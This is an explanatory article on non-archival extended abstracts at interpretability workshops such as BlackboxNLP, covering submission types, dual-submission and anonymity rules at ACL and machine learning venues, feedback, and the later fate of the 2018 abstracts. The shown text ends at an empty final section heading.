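# Non-archival extended abstracts at interpretability workshops

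## What a non-archival extended abstract is and which workshops take them

A non-archival extended abstract is a short paper presented at a workshop that does not count as a publication, so researchers can still publish the full work later at a conference or in a journal. The format is common at workshops on interpretability, the study of what happens inside language models and why they produce their outputs. BlackboxNLP, a yearly workshop on analysing and interpreting neural networks for natural language processing (NLP), has taken extended abstracts since its first edition in 2018. Some workshops at the large machine learning conferences treat everything on their programme as non-archival.

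A workshop is a smaller meeting attached to a conference. It covers one topic, usually in one day, and has its own organisers, call for papers and reviewers, while the conference covers a whole field over several days and carries most of the prestige. The BlackboxNLP workshop is nearly always held at EMNLP, one of the main conferences on language processing. The only exception that BlackboxNLP (2026) lists is 2019, when it was held at the annual conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). A workshop can still be large. Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019), who organised the first BlackboxNLP, reported in *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* that more than 600 EMNLP attendees signed up for it.

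Proceedings are the volume of papers that a conference or workshop publishes. ACL puts the proceedings of its conferences and their workshops in the ACL Anthology, a permanent online archive whose volumes for ACL's annual meeting go back to 1979 (ACL, 2024). A workshop paper in the Anthology counts as published.

In many sciences, researchers preview their work in a conference talk and then publish it in a journal. In language processing and machine learning, the conference paper is usually the publication, and the main conferences want unpublished work. If a workshop published everything it accepted, a researcher with a promising half-finished result would have to choose between showing it now and saving it for a better venue. The field therefore divides workshop papers into archival ones, which appear in permanent proceedings and count as published, and non-archival ones, which researchers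 can present and still submit elsewhere.

### BlackboxNLP's three submission types in 2026

For the ninth edition, in Budapest in October 2026, BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2026) gave authors three ways in.

| | Archival paper | Non-archival extended abstract | Special-track paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, not counting references | up to 8 pages | 2 pages | up to 6 pages |
| Content | completed, original, unpublished research | work in progress, or work already out (or due out) at another venue | reproductions of established interpretability results |
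| Authors' names | hidden | may appear | hidden |
| Review | double-blind | not double-blind | double-blind |
| Publication | workshop proceedings in the ACL Anthology | none | workshop proceedings, by implication |
| Presentation | poster or talk | poster or talk | poster or talk |

(Double-blind review means that authors and reviewers don't know each other's names.)

The abstract track serves two groups of researchers. The first has work that is too early to publish as an archival paper, which has to report results, whereas an abstract may describe work still under way. The second has already published its work, or is about to, and wants to present it to interpretability researchers, which is called cross-submission. The lack of anonymity makes most sense for the second group, since a published paper already carries its authors' names.

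The copy of BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2026) on ACL's portal also allows archival papers, but not abstracts, to be submitted with existing reviews from ACL Rolling Review (ARR), the shared reviewing service for the main ACL conferences. The organisers then decide based on those reviews. The call gives a rule on dual submission, meaning the same work under review at two venues at once, only for the archival track.

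Officially, all three types compete for the same talks and posters, but abstracts have usually been presented as posters. Two of the 2018 abstracts got talks, one on sparse attention and one on extracting syntactic trees from a translation model. From 2019 to 2023, every abstract in the workshop's programmes was a poster.

Special-track papers appear to be archival, though neither the track's description in the call nor the challenge's own page, BlackboxNLP (2026), states this directly. In this track, also called the Reproducibility Challenge, authors rerun well-known interpretability results with proper controls, on new models or new data. The call's instructions for final versions include special-track papers among the "accepted archival papers" that get one extra page. The instructions give the new totals as nine pages for full papers and six for special-track papers. Adding a page to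 a six-page limit would give seven, so one of the special-track numbers is presumably left over from a draft.

BlackboxNLP (2025) also set a precedent when it told entrants to that year's shared task, a competition between interpretability methods, that their reports would be archival and would appear in the Anthology. Archival publication fits the purpose of the special track, which is to give narrow replication work a venue when it has trouble finding one; a venue that didn't publish the work would be of little benefit. Authors should assume that a special-track paper is a publication. Someone who hopes to expand a replication into a conference paper would do better to send two pages to the abstract track, or to ask the organisers first.

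### The abstract track since 2018

The track's first call for papers, *Workshop* (Linzen, 2018), described the extended abstracts as "non-archival in order to allow submission to another venue". The limit was, and still is, two pages plus references, and authors could include their names.

The organisers of the first BlackboxNLP workshop printed its extended abstracts in the proceedings. *Proceedings of the First Workshop* (BlackboxNLP, 2018) lists 33 "Archival Papers" followed by 23 "Extended Abstracts", with continuous page numbering. The abstracts start at page 316 and are about three pages each. One is the short version of GLUE, a benchmark for language understanding. Curran Associates later sold the whole volume as a bound book. The workshop received 76 submissions according to the proceedings, or 75 according to Alishahi and colleagues, and neither source splits the total by type.

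Technically, the organisers had not broken a promise. In the 2018 call, they committed to publishing the archival papers and did not say they would keep the abstracts out. But as this case shows, "archival" and "non-archival" describe how a paper counts, and a non-archival paper can still have a permanent copy. An author from 2018 could truthfully describe an abstract as non-archival even though anyone could look it up in a volume with an ISBN.

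In the call for its second edition, BlackboxNLP (2019) announced that abstracts would appear on the workshop's website but not in the proceedings. BlackboxNLP's *Proceedings of the Second Workshop* (2019) includes only their titles and authors, in the day's programme. The introduction reports 29 archival papers and 16 abstracts, but the contents list 28 papers and the programme has 17 further titles, so one accepted paper may have switched to non-archival after the introduction was written.

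Later editions kept abstracts out of the volume and gradually promised to post less about them on the website. BlackboxNLP (2020) promised to post the abstracts there, and BlackboxNLP (2022) promised to post only the titles. The calls for 2025 and 2026 don't mention posting either on the website.

The introductions to the proceedings also give the number of abstracts accepted. BlackboxNLP (2020) had nine and BlackboxNLP (2021) had eight, listed in the programme as "Non-archival papers (posters)". The 2021 archival total includes two papers that came through ARR. The 2022 archival total is 37, based on the table of contents; the figure of 33 in the introduction to BlackboxNLP's *Proceedings of the Workshop* (2022) covers only the posters. The last row is from BlackboxNLP's *Proceedings of the Sixth Workshop* (2023).

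| Edition | Archival papers | Extended abstracts | Abstracts as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlackboxNLP 2018 | 33 | 23 | 41% |
| BlackboxNLP 2019 | 29 | 16 | 36% |
| BlackboxNLP 2020 | 31 | 9 | 23% |
| BlackboxNLP 2021 | 43 | 8 | 16% |
| BlackboxNLP 2022 | 37 | 13 | 26% |
| BlackboxNLP 2023 | 29 | 17 | 37% |

The end of printing doesn't explain the timing of the dip, since the first unprinted year still had 16 abstracts. The sharp fall came in 2020, when the workshop met entirely online, and 2021 was partly online. The main benefit of presenting an abstract is an afternoon of conversation at a poster, so a virtual meeting may have removed much of the reason to submit one. This is a guess, and six data points are too few to settle it.

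In 2020, the workshop also began giving poster slots to papers from Findings, a series for papers that ACL conferences accept outside the main programme. There were 28 of these posters in 2022 and 19 in 2023, outnumbering the abstracts in both years. For an author with a Findings paper, a poster slot served much the same purpose as a cross-submission but didn't require a two-page version.

### Which published work may come back as an abstract

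The rule on cross-submissions has moved back and forth. In 2018 an abstract could present published work only if that work had appeared in "a non-NLP venue", so papers from machine learning or cognitive science conferences qualified but EMNLP papers did not. This suited a workshop that wanted ideas from psychology and neuroscience, because it brought in work the NLP audience would probably have missed and excluded work they could already hear about at the main conference. The 2019 and 2020 calls use the same wording, as does BlackboxNLP (2021).

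In 2022 BlackboxNLP accepted work from any venue, including work accepted but not yet published, as long as it was dated 2021 or 2022. Under that call, every submission also had to be anonymous, apparently including abstracts, which was not the case in the calls before and after it. BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2023) again limited previously published work to "a non-NLP venue".

BlackboxNLP relaxed its rule on work from other venues during 2024. An earlier announcement (BlackboxNLP, 2024) accepted such work only from non-NLP venues, but the *Last Call for Papers* (2024) accepted work from any venue in 2024 or 2025. The *Call for Papers* (2025) and its 2026 successor also drop the date limit, accepting work that has appeared, or is due to appear, in "another venue" with no further condition.

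This looks more like recycled text than a dispute over policy. The earlier 2024 announcement gives deadlines in 2023 for a workshop in November 2024, so someone evidently worked from an old file. The old rule also returned in 2023, the same year that five of the six organisers from 2022 left. Whatever the cause, authors can't assume that the rule from two years ago still applies. A paper accepted at EMNLP was ineligible as an abstract in 2023 but is eligible under the 2026 call. Work in progress has been welcome throughout.

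### Workshops that are non-archival throughout

Machine learning workshops often handle the problem by not having proceedings. Among these, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop is the closest counterpart to BlackboxNLP. It covers reverse engineering the computations inside neural networks, which is also on BlackboxNLP's list of topics. It was held at two of the largest machine learning conferences, ICML in 2024 and NeurIPS in 2025, and returned to ICML for 2026, in Seoul.

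The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's organisers wrote in an April newsletter, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026), that they welcome work at any stage because the workshop is non-archival. This includes unpublished work, papers under review at NeurIPS and papers already accepted to the main ICML conference. The deadline was May 8, decisions were due on June 12, and the workshop was set for July 10 or 11.

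Workshops outside interpretability do this too. In the call for its workshop alongside NeurIPS, Black in AI (2024) described the format as non-archival and accepted papers that had appeared elsewhere or would later.

The main difference for authors between BlackboxNLP and the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop is that BlackboxNLP limits non-archival submissions to two pages. A group with eight pages of finished results that wants comments before trying a bigger conference has to cut the paper to two pages or publish it in BlackboxNLP's proceedings. Every paper at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop is non-archival, so authors don't have to shorten their work to keep it out of proceedings. The workshop also takes papers from its own host conference, so it doesn't need BlackboxNLP's changing rule about where published work may come from.

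Non-archival status is a disadvantage for researchers who want the workshop paper to be the final publication of their work. A modest but complete result can appear in the ACL Anthology through BlackboxNLP's archival track and count as a publication. A paper presented at a workshop without proceedings has to be submitted to another venue to be formally published.

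## When the same work may be submitted again

By labelling work non-archival, BlackboxNLP gives up its own claim to it, but the main venue (the conference or journal where the authors want the full paper to appear) still decides what counts as prior publication. ACL's workshop for students is an example. The ACL 2026 page *Student Research Workshop* says authors may submit non-archival papers to any venue in future, with one exception. The workshop's *Important Dates* adds that the other venue must have a similar policy on double submission.

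Whether a main venue allows the same work to be submitted again usually depends on whether the earlier version is published, whether another venue is still reviewing it, how much the two versions share, and whether the earlier one reveals the authors' names.

### Whether the earlier version counts as published

ACL conferences used to let authors submit extended versions of workshop papers. ACL's *Double Submission Policy for Conferences*, last updated in November 2020, treated papers from conferences with proceedings as previously published work, but exempted a workshop paper if the new submission extended it with, for example, new results, deeper analysis or further experiments. Authors had to list the workshop paper on the title page and explain what they had added, and the programme chairs made the final decision. The policy did not distinguish between archival and non-archival workshops,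 so someone could publish a paper in BlackboxNLP's proceedings, run more experiments and submit the longer version to ACL.

Under its 2026 call, ACL Rolling Review (ARR), the shared reviewing service, refuses "without exception" any paper that overlaps significantly in content or results with one that has been or will be published elsewhere. The call makes no allowance for extended versions of archival workshop papers.

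ACL's ethics rules are more permissive about extended papers. *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024) describes publishing early ideas in a workshop and more developed work at a conference as a common practice that ACL accepts. Authors must disclose and cite the earlier version and explain how the new one differs. This is hard to reconcile with ARR's ban on significant overlap, and neither the 2020 policy nor the ethics policy explicitly states that ARR's call takes precedence. But papers reach the main conferences through ARR, which can reject them without review, so authors should plan to meet ARR's stricter rule.

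A non-archival abstract passes this test at ARR, because nobody has published it. The machine learning conferences reach a similar result by exempting workshops:

- ICML, in its 2026 call, rules out papers that are substantially similar to work already published, accepted for publication or submitted in parallel to another conference or journal. It exempts work presented at workshops "without published proceedings".
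- ICLR has nearly the same rule for its 2027 conference, and defines the exempt workshops as venues that don't have publication proceedings.
- NeurIPS (2026) permits dual submission to non-archival workshops. It also tells reviewers who have seen similar work at a workshop not to mention the workshop paper in their review, to protect the authors' anonymity.

These exemptions fit the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, which has no archival track. They fit BlackboxNLP less well, because it publishes proceedings but leaves the abstracts out of them. ICML and ICLR grant exemptions by type of workshop rather than type of paper, so read literally, they don't exempt a BlackboxNLP abstract. The abstract probably doesn't need an exemption, because it is unpublished and is no longer under review once BlackboxNLP has made its decision. An archival BlackboxNLP paper is published, so its authors can't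 submit the same work to ICML or ICLR.

ICLR also calls rejected papers "non-archival". Their authors may submit them elsewhere, changed or unchanged, even though the submitted versions, the reviews and the authors' names stay online. The abstracts BlackboxNLP printed in 2018 were a similar case.

### Whether another venue is still reviewing it

A paper is under review at ARR from submission until the meta-review, in which an area chair sums up the reviews and judges whether the paper needs revision. After the meta-review, authors may send the paper wherever they like. Authors who withdraw before the meta-review but more than 48 hours after the deadline have to sit out the next cycle.

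ARR's call and its guide for authors describe the ban during this period differently. The call limits it to journals and "refereed and archival conferences and workshops", while the guide forbids submitting the paper elsewhere, without that qualifier. It is therefore slightly unclear whether an author may send BlackboxNLP a two-page abstract of a paper that ARR is reviewing. Even the call's wording may not exempt the abstract, because it refers to workshops rather than tracks, and BlackboxNLP as a whole is refereed and archival.

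The abstract is most likely fine. Bans on dual submission exist mainly to stop two venues from reviewing, and perhaps accepting, the same paper for publication, and BlackboxNLP won't publish the abstract. Authors who want certainty can ask ARR's editors or wait for the meta-review.

For archival papers, BlackboxNLP's rule has changed several times. In 2018 the workshop allowed authors to submit the same paper to it and to EMNLP or another conference. The organisers asked authors to tell them promptly if they decided to withdraw a paper accepted elsewhere, and warned that dual submissions "increase reviewing burden for the whole community". *29.2149, Calls* (Linzen, 2018), the version of the call mailed out that May, does not mention dual submission, so the organisers seem to have added the clause later.

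By 2022 BlackboxNLP no longer allowed dual submission for the archival track. In 2025 the workshop allowed it again, and its call's only instruction about this was to check the other venue's policy. The call omitted a rule on that year's homepage that authors could not submit the same paper to both BlackboxNLP and EMNLP, including through ARR.

For 2026, BlackboxNLP dropped the exception and allows dual submission whenever the other venue does too. Interpretability researchers could use this permission at few prominent conferences. ARR refuses papers that are under review at archival workshops, even if the workshop allows dual submission. NeurIPS prohibits authors from sending a paper to another archival venue while NeurIPS is reviewing it. ICML and ICLR exempt only workshops without proceedings from their dual-submission rules.

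Under the 2026 rule, authors must withdraw a paper from the other venue if BlackboxNLP accepts it for the archival track, a condition they could easily overlook. The 2020 ACL policy gave the conference priority instead, requiring authors to withdraw a paper from any workshop if they were going to present it at ACL. Under the 2026 rule, authors could lose the chance to publish a paper at a conference if the workshop accepts it first.

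### How much the two versions may share

ARR sets two limits on what a submission may have in common with the authors' other work. At most 10% of its tokens (roughly, its words) may come from other publications, and it must have "no overlap in stated contributions". The second limit is harder to satisfy, because authors can rewrite every sentence of an archival workshop paper and still break the rule if both papers claim the same finding as their contribution.

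ARR also discourages thin slicing, or dividing one piece of research into several small papers. Authors with related papers under submission at the same time must cite each paper in the other, discuss the differences in the related work section and upload anonymised copies for the reviewers. ARR credits ICML with this approach. ICML treats concurrent ICML submissions that share authors as prior work, so one paper can make another too incremental to accept. NeurIPS does the same with concurrent archival submissions to any venue and may reject both papers.

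Extended abstracts fall outside the NeurIPS rule because they aren't archival. Their position is less clear at ACL venues because of the wording of the ethics policy. Cahill and colleagues apply the 10% limit to text shared with anything published anywhere or with "any other works submitted to ACL venues". They count workshops at ACL conferences as ACL venues, and works include anything that authors create for review or presentation, so a BlackboxNLP abstract counts as a work submitted to an ACL venue.

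If the limit does apply, it is easy to exceed. Ten percent of an eight-page paper is four-fifths of a page, and a two-page abstract pasted in whole would make up about 25% of the paper. But an author could copy all eight pages from their own preprint, since the policy exempts authors' own preprints.

There are good reasons to doubt that ACL means the limit to cover abstracts. ARR's call refers to text from other *publications*, and an abstract left out of the proceedings isn't one. Cahill and colleagues attribute the limit to the number of submissions with duplicated content, which sounds like a problem with full papers. The clause also can't apply to every earlier submission, because ARR lets authors revise and resubmit a paper it has already reviewed. Presumably the earlier version doesn't count as an "other" work, and an abstract that previews a paper could be treated the same way.

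The ban on overlapping contributions also suggests that non-archival abstracts don't count. An abstract normally has the same main contribution as the full paper, so if abstracts counted, rewriting would not help, and the track would be useless to anyone hoping to publish the work at an ACL conference. This is an interpretation, not a ruling. Writing the full paper from scratch meets the 10% limit with little extra work. To address the shared contribution, authors can disclose the abstract and, if they are worried, ask ARR's editors before the deadline.

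### Authors' names and preprints

Until early 2024, posting an abstract online with names on it could break ACL's anonymity rules, even if nobody regarded the abstract as a publication. During the anonymity period, which began one month before a conference's submission deadline and lasted until the paper was accepted, rejected or withdrawn, authors could not put a version of the paper online under their names. ACL wrote in its author guidelines that "an abstract is a version of the paper that it summarizes".

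Posting an abstract with its authors' names on BlackboxNLP's website during the target conference's anonymity period would have broken this rule.

Authors could post the abstract before the anonymity period began, but they then had to tell the programme chairs and could not update it. ACL also asked them not to advertise it on social media or do anything else that would further compromise double-blind review. The rule covered online versions, so a poster in a conference hall wasn't clearly a breach, but presenting one under your own name fit poorly with that request.

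The old restrictions apply only to papers submitted for deadlines before January 12, 2024. ARR says it has had no anonymity period since February 15, 2024, and NAACL, the ACL conference for the Americas, confirms there is none for its 2027 edition. The submission itself must still be anonymous, and ACL still cautions authors against extensive advertising.

ARR's submission form still includes one optional restriction. Authors can choose "no non-anonymous preprint", which commits them not to post a preprint until the meta-reviews are out. If they break the commitment, ARR can reject the paper without review. In return, anonymous submissions get priority in borderline acceptance decisions and are eligible for special awards.

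ARR's optional commitment is about preprints, so presenting a poster shouldn't violate it. Putting the two-page abstract on arXiv or a personal website under the authors' names is riskier. ARR's call doesn't define a preprint for this purpose, and the abstract would have counted as a version of the paper under ACL's old definition. Authors who have made the commitment should keep the abstract offline until the meta-reviews arrive.

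The machine learning conferences allow preprints that name their authors but restrict how authors talk about them. ICML lets authors give talks about work under review but forbids them to advertise it as an ICML submission, so a workshop poster cannot include the words "under review at ICML". NeurIPS bars similar wording from public versions and may treat aggressive advertising as a violation.

Venues have different rules about mentioning the earlier version in the new paper. ICML tells authors not to refer to a non-anonymous version that they have posted online. ACL's ethics policy requires them to disclose similar earlier publications and cite them in a way that preserves anonymity. Citing an unpublished abstract is awkward because ARR discourages papers from relying on documents that reviewers can't see. Including an anonymised copy in the supplementary material would be a sensible solution.

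### A dated example from 2026

Suppose a group has a promising result in July 2026 and wants to publish the full paper at NAACL 2027. The dates below come from BlackboxNLP and from NAACL's *Call for Main Conference Papers* (2026).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 17, 2026 | BlackboxNLP deadline for direct submissions |
| September 8 | BlackboxNLP decisions |
| September 20 | Final versions of BlackboxNLP's archival papers due |
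| October 12 | ARR deadline for NAACL 2027 |
| October 28 or 29 | BlackboxNLP workshop |
| December 18 | ARR meta-reviews |
| December 23 | Deadline for committing the paper to NAACL |
| February 10, 2027 | NAACL decisions |

The group sends a two-page abstract by July 17, and BlackboxNLP accepts it on September 8. When the full paper goes to ARR on October 12, the abstract is neither published nor under review, so the uncertainty about simultaneous review doesn't apply. The group has written the paper from scratch, and it shares well under 10% of its text with the abstract.

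The poster session falls 16 or 17 days into ARR's review period. This doesn't break ARR's ban on submitting the paper elsewhere during review, because the group submitted its abstract three months earlier. A reviewer of the paper might see the poster and recognise the work, but no ACL rule forbids the group to present it. If the group chose the no-preprint option, it can't hand out a link to the full paper at the poster, and visitors have to wait until December 18 to read it.

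EACL, ACL's European conference, takes its 2027 papers from an earlier ARR cycle, which closed on August 3 while BlackboxNLP was still considering the abstracts. A group aiming for EACL would have had to rely on ARR's ban not covering non-archival abstracts.

Suppose the group instead sends BlackboxNLP an archival paper on July 17. BlackboxNLP would allow the dual submission, but the group can't submit the paper to the August ARR cycle because ARR doesn't accept papers that are under review at an archival workshop.

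If BlackboxNLP accepts the paper and the group goes ahead with publication, the group cannot submit it to ARR on October 12 either. ARR's rule includes papers that will be published, so it applies even if the proceedings have not appeared by then. Under the 2020 policy, a few extra experiments would have been enough to allow resubmission, but the group now needs a paper with different contributions and almost entirely new text.

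The group could still try to withdraw the paper before the final version is due on September 20. That would free it for ARR but waste the workshop reviewers' time. BlackboxNLP's call has no option for moving accepted archival papers to the abstract track, so the group would have to ask the organisers. If BlackboxNLP rejects the paper, the group won't need to withdraw it or switch tracks, because the work will be unpublished and no longer under review. The group will then have 34 days to revise it for ARR.

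## What feedback authors get, and what became of the 2018 abstracts

Authors can get feedback on an extended abstract from written reviews, which arrive with the decision, and from conversation at the poster months later, but at BlackboxNLP they can count only on the conversation.

### Written reviews

BlackboxNLP doesn't specify in its 2026 call how many people read an abstract or whether authors receive comments. Reviewers may well send useful comments, but authors can't count on them.

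The two-page limit also restricts what a careful reviewer can check. An abstract that short has room for a claim, an outline of the method and one main result. A reviewer can use these to judge whether the question is new, whether the method could answer it and whether an obvious comparison is missing. The abstract rarely has room to show that the result holds for other models and datasets, or to explain how the authors chose their settings.

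In one of the 2018 abstracts, Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman asked which training tasks teach a network the most syntax. They used diagnostic classifiers, which are small models trained to predict something, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's internal states. According to Alishahi and colleagues, the classifiers were also quite accurate on networks with random, untrained weights. A classifier's success therefore doesn't prove that the network has learned syntax, because the classifier itself could be learning the task. Someone who reads two pages about a similar study can ask whether the authors tried an untrained network, but needs the full paper to check that they made the comparison properly.

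Some machine learning workshops review longer submissions. Actionable Interpretability, a non-archival workshop at ICML 2025, took papers of up to four or eight pages, plus appendices, and reviewed them double-blind. It had no rebuttal phase, so authors couldn't answer a reviewer who had misunderstood them. This matters less at a non-archival workshop than at a conference, since authors can clear up the misunderstanding in the version they submit for publication.

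The same workshop had a separate track for papers already accepted at ICML, which its organisers checked only for relevance. Authors presenting finished work at BlackboxNLP can probably expect a similar check, because reviewers at another venue have already assessed the science.

Specialist workshops can also find reviewers who know the methods well. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) invited anyone who had written a mechanistic interpretability paper to volunteer as a reviewer for its NeurIPS 2025 edition. These reviewers are more likely than those at a general conference to recognise a known flaw in a technique, though having written one paper doesn't make someone a good reviewer.

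ACL Rolling Review (ARR) has the most thorough process of the three. According to its *Peer review process participants*, each paper gets at least three reviews, which should cover the paper's strengths and weaknesses and give constructive advice. Authors can then discuss the reviews with the reviewers, who update them if necessary. An area chair presses reviewers to improve poor reviews, then writes the meta-review.

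| | Length, not counting references | Review | Can authors reply? | Deadline to result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlackboxNLP abstract, 2026 | 2 pages | not double-blind, number of reviewers not stated | not stated | 53 days |
| Actionable Interpretability, 2025 | up to 4 or 8 pages | double-blind, number of reviewers not stated | no | 31 days |
| ARR, October 2026 cycle | up to 4 or 8 pages | double-blind, at least three reviews and a meta-review | yes | 67 days |

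ARR's reviews are less useful for specialised work because ARR asks reviewers to judge every paper as if it were going to the ACL conference. ARR warns that a paper with low scores may still suit a more specialised venue. ARR is also a poor place for a half-finished idea, because reviewers have to decide whether the paper merits acceptance as it stands.

Non-archival submissions can receive more than light review. The EACL Student Research Workshop (2026) reviewed every submission double-blind, and 94.5% of them received at least three reviews. Seven of the 77 papers it accepted were non-archival. The ACL Student Research Workshop (2025) assigned at least two reviewers to each submission, and 19 of its 104 accepted papers were non-archival. Both workshops also offered students mentoring before review, and 75 students applied for it at the ACL workshop. A student with early interpretability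 results who mainly wants written comments may therefore do better at a student workshop than in BlackboxNLP's abstract track.

### Conversation at the poster

The two-page limit matters much less at a poster, because visitors can ask about whatever the abstract left out and authors can show further results on a laptop. The visitors have also chosen to attend a workshop on the subject.

The potential audience is large. More than 600 people signed up for the first BlackboxNLP, though that figure doesn't show how many came or looked at the posters. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report over 600 attendees at the NeurIPS 2025 workshop in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*.

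Authors share that audience with many other posters. In 2018, each poster had one session of 60 or 70 minutes, according to the programme in *The 2018 EMNLP Workshop BlackboxNLP* (Linzen, Chrupała and Alishahi, 2018). In 2023, more than 60 posters shared a single 90-minute session. BlackboxNLP (2025) gave abstracts more time, showing all 26 in both poster sessions, for two and a half hours in total, alongside 32 archival papers.

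Poster conversations are most useful to authors who are still deciding what to do next. For example, one abstract in BlackboxNLP's *Accepted Papers* for 2025 compares the input and output weights of individual neurons in 12 language models, to see whether each neuron strengthens or weakens the signal it detects. It reports that strengthening neurons dominate in the early-middle layers, while later layers tend more towards weakening. Three checks were still under way: case studies of single neurons, a comparison with how often neurons activate, and ablation experiments, which remove neurons to see what changes. A visitor who had already tried one of these could save the authors weeks of work.

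Many of the other 2025 abstracts seem to report finished results. Their authors can still learn which objections people raise, but they have less freedom to change the direction of the research.

Feedback from poster conversations has its own weaknesses. Visitors can skip any poster, and their comments go unrecorded unless the authors write them down. Visitors also hear the authors explain the work, so the authors can't tell from their questions whether a stranger could follow the written paper.

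Feedback from conversations at the workshop also comes late. The 2026 workshop took place at least 103 days after the submission deadline. In the earlier example, visitors' comments could help the group answer its ARR reviewers or prepare a final version, but they came too late to improve the version already under review.

### Submissions and acceptances

BlackboxNLP has become more selective overall. The figures below combine all types of submission, and the 2025 total includes three shared-task papers.

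| Edition | Submissions | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlackboxNLP 2018 | 76 | 56 | 74% |
| BlackboxNLP 2023 | 66 | 46 | 70% |
| BlackboxNLP 2025 | 99 | 57 | 58% |

The organisers don't publish separate submission numbers for abstracts, so nobody outside the committee can calculate their acceptance rate. Abstracts are popular again. In 2025 BlackboxNLP accepted 26 abstracts and 28 full papers, so abstracts made up 48% of the combined total, a larger share than in any edition from 2018 to 2023.

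The student workshops are more selective: the ACL workshop accepted 32% of submissions in 2025 and the EACL workshop about 42% in 2026.

Workshops have to compete for a place at the machine learning conferences. Neu and Paquette report in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* that ICML received 247 workshop proposals and had space for 44. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop was among those chosen, but the chairs also considered whether to give a returning workshop's place to a new group, so a particular workshop may not be there next year.

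### What became of ten of the 2018 abstracts

The abstracts from 2018 are old enough to show what happened to the work afterwards. Of ten that can be followed, six had a full paper published or accepted elsewhere by the time the workshop met on November 1:

- Adam Poliak and colleagues had a paper with the same title at EMNLP. It was about test problems for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.
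- Phu Mon Htut, Kyunghyun Cho and Samuel Bowman also had an EMNLP paper with the same title, on replicating a model that learns grammar from plain text.
- Clara Vania and Adam Lopez covered their finding about grammatical case in a longer EMNLP paper with Andreas Grivas, *What do character-level models learn about morphology?*
- Hendrik Strobelt and colleagues presented Seq2Seq-Vis, a tool for debugging translation models, at IEEE VAST, a conference on visual analytics.
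- Pranava Madhyastha, Josiah Wang and Lucia Specia published their study of image captioning at the British Machine Vision Conference.
- Lyan Verwimp and colleagues published their study of how long language models retain a word at Interspeech, a speech conference.

Three more abstracts later led to full papers. Naomi Saphra and Adam Lopez published their work on the order in which language models learn linguistic information at NAACL in 2019. David Mareček and Rudolf Rosa published theirs, on finding syntactic trees inside a translation model, in BlackboxNLP's own proceedings that year. Denis Paperno's study of how networks learn a small artificial language appeared in the journal *Computational Linguistics* in 2022.

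The tenth abstract, by Zhang and Bowman, appears to have no conference or journal version, though they had posted a longer preprint in September 2018.

These ten are not a random sample, because they favour work that is easy to trace. For four of them, Alishahi and colleagues also cite a second 2018 work by the same authors. The other 13 include GLUE, which ICLR published in 2019, but probably also a larger share of projects that never became full papers.

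Three of the first six abstracts had papers at EMNLP. BlackboxNLP then barred work already published at NLP venues, but these abstracts probably didn't break that rule, because the EMNLP papers had not yet appeared when authors submitted the abstracts, and the workshop allowed dual submission that year.

For those six projects, the poster session came too late to change the full papers, so the workshop can't be credited with their publication. The authors could still find new readers and get ideas for their next project.

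Mareček and Rosa's project is the one the workshop most plausibly helped. They described the abstract as work in progress and presented it as a talk. In 2018 they extracted trees from the model's attention weights, which control how much each word draws on the others, and discussed how the trees compared with syntactic theory. In the 2019 paper they measured how well such trees matched treebanks, which are collections of sentences with known syntactic structure. Someone in the audience could easily have suggested this measurement, but it was also the obvious next step.

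Saphra and Lopez's case is weaker evidence that the workshop helped, because they already had a longer preprint in 2018. More generally, publication after a workshop doesn't show that the workshop helped. Researchers with promising projects are more likely both to have an abstract accepted and to publish a paper later, whatever feedback they get at the poster.

The organisers' report on the 2018 workshop and the introductions to the proceedings count papers and sometimes attendees, but don't measure whether comments changed anyone's work. A fair test could compare projects that the workshop narrowly accepted with ones it narrowly rejected, but it would need records of the rejected abstracts, which BlackboxNLP doesn't publish.

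### Presenting early work or posting it online

Organisers encourage researchers to bring early work. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop welcomes work at any stage, and the ACL Student Research Workshop promotes itself as a place to get constructive feedback. Organisers know what happens at their events, but they also want submissions, so their encouragement is weak evidence that presenting early work helps researchers.

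The main argument against waiting for a workshop is speed. Authors can post a preprint or forum article as soon as they have written it, and may get comments the same day. It can be any length, so readers can check details that a two-page abstract leaves out. Authors also save the cost of attending a conference, although BlackboxNLP offered online presentations in 2025.

Posting a paper online doesn't guarantee readers. A well-known group may get detailed comments within hours, while a student's first preprint may get none. An accepted abstract at least puts the student in a room with people who work on the subject. The deadline also forces authors to decide on their main claim, which can be useful even if nobody stops at the poster.

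Most authors can both post a preprint and present an abstract. BlackboxNLP accepts papers that are already on preprint servers, no matter how long ago they were posted, and Zhang and Bowman posted a preprint before presenting their abstract. Authors who have promised ARR not to post a preprint under their own names are the exception. A poster is one of the few ways they can get comments from strangers before the meta-review arrives.

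## Credit, citation and the scattered record

The ACL Anthology gives each paper in the BlackboxNLP proceedings its own page, with a PDF, a citation to copy and a DOI, a permanent identifier that libraries and citation indexes use. An extended abstract outside the proceedings has none of these. Its authors can list the presentation on a CV, but someone who wants to read or cite the work may find only a title.

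### What is left of past abstracts

All 23 abstracts from 2018 are still easy to find. Like the archival papers, each has its own web page, page numbers and DOI in the Anthology's records for the *Proceedings of the 2018 EMNLP Workshop BlackboxNLP* (Linzen, Chrupała and Alishahi, 2018).

The most durable record of an abstract from 2019 to 2023 is its title in the workshop programme, so a reader has to know the year to find it. Access to the texts that the organisers promised to post in 2019 and 2020 depends on someone maintaining the workshop's website. For 2025, the website's list of accepted papers gives the findings of at least some abstracts, including the study of neurons mentioned earlier.

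An abstract's title is an unreliable way to find the longer paper, because authors often change it. Someone who knew only the title of Clara Vania and Adam Lopez's 2018 abstract, *Explicitly modeling case improves neural dependency parsing*, could easily miss their longer paper on character-level models.

Other non-archival workshops keep better records. The organisers of a workshop on creative work with AI report in *Human-AI Co-Creativity* (2026) that the workshop's website has PDFs of its 49 accepted papers, along with authors' posters. They still describe the papers as non-archival.

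### OpenReview and arXiv as substitutes

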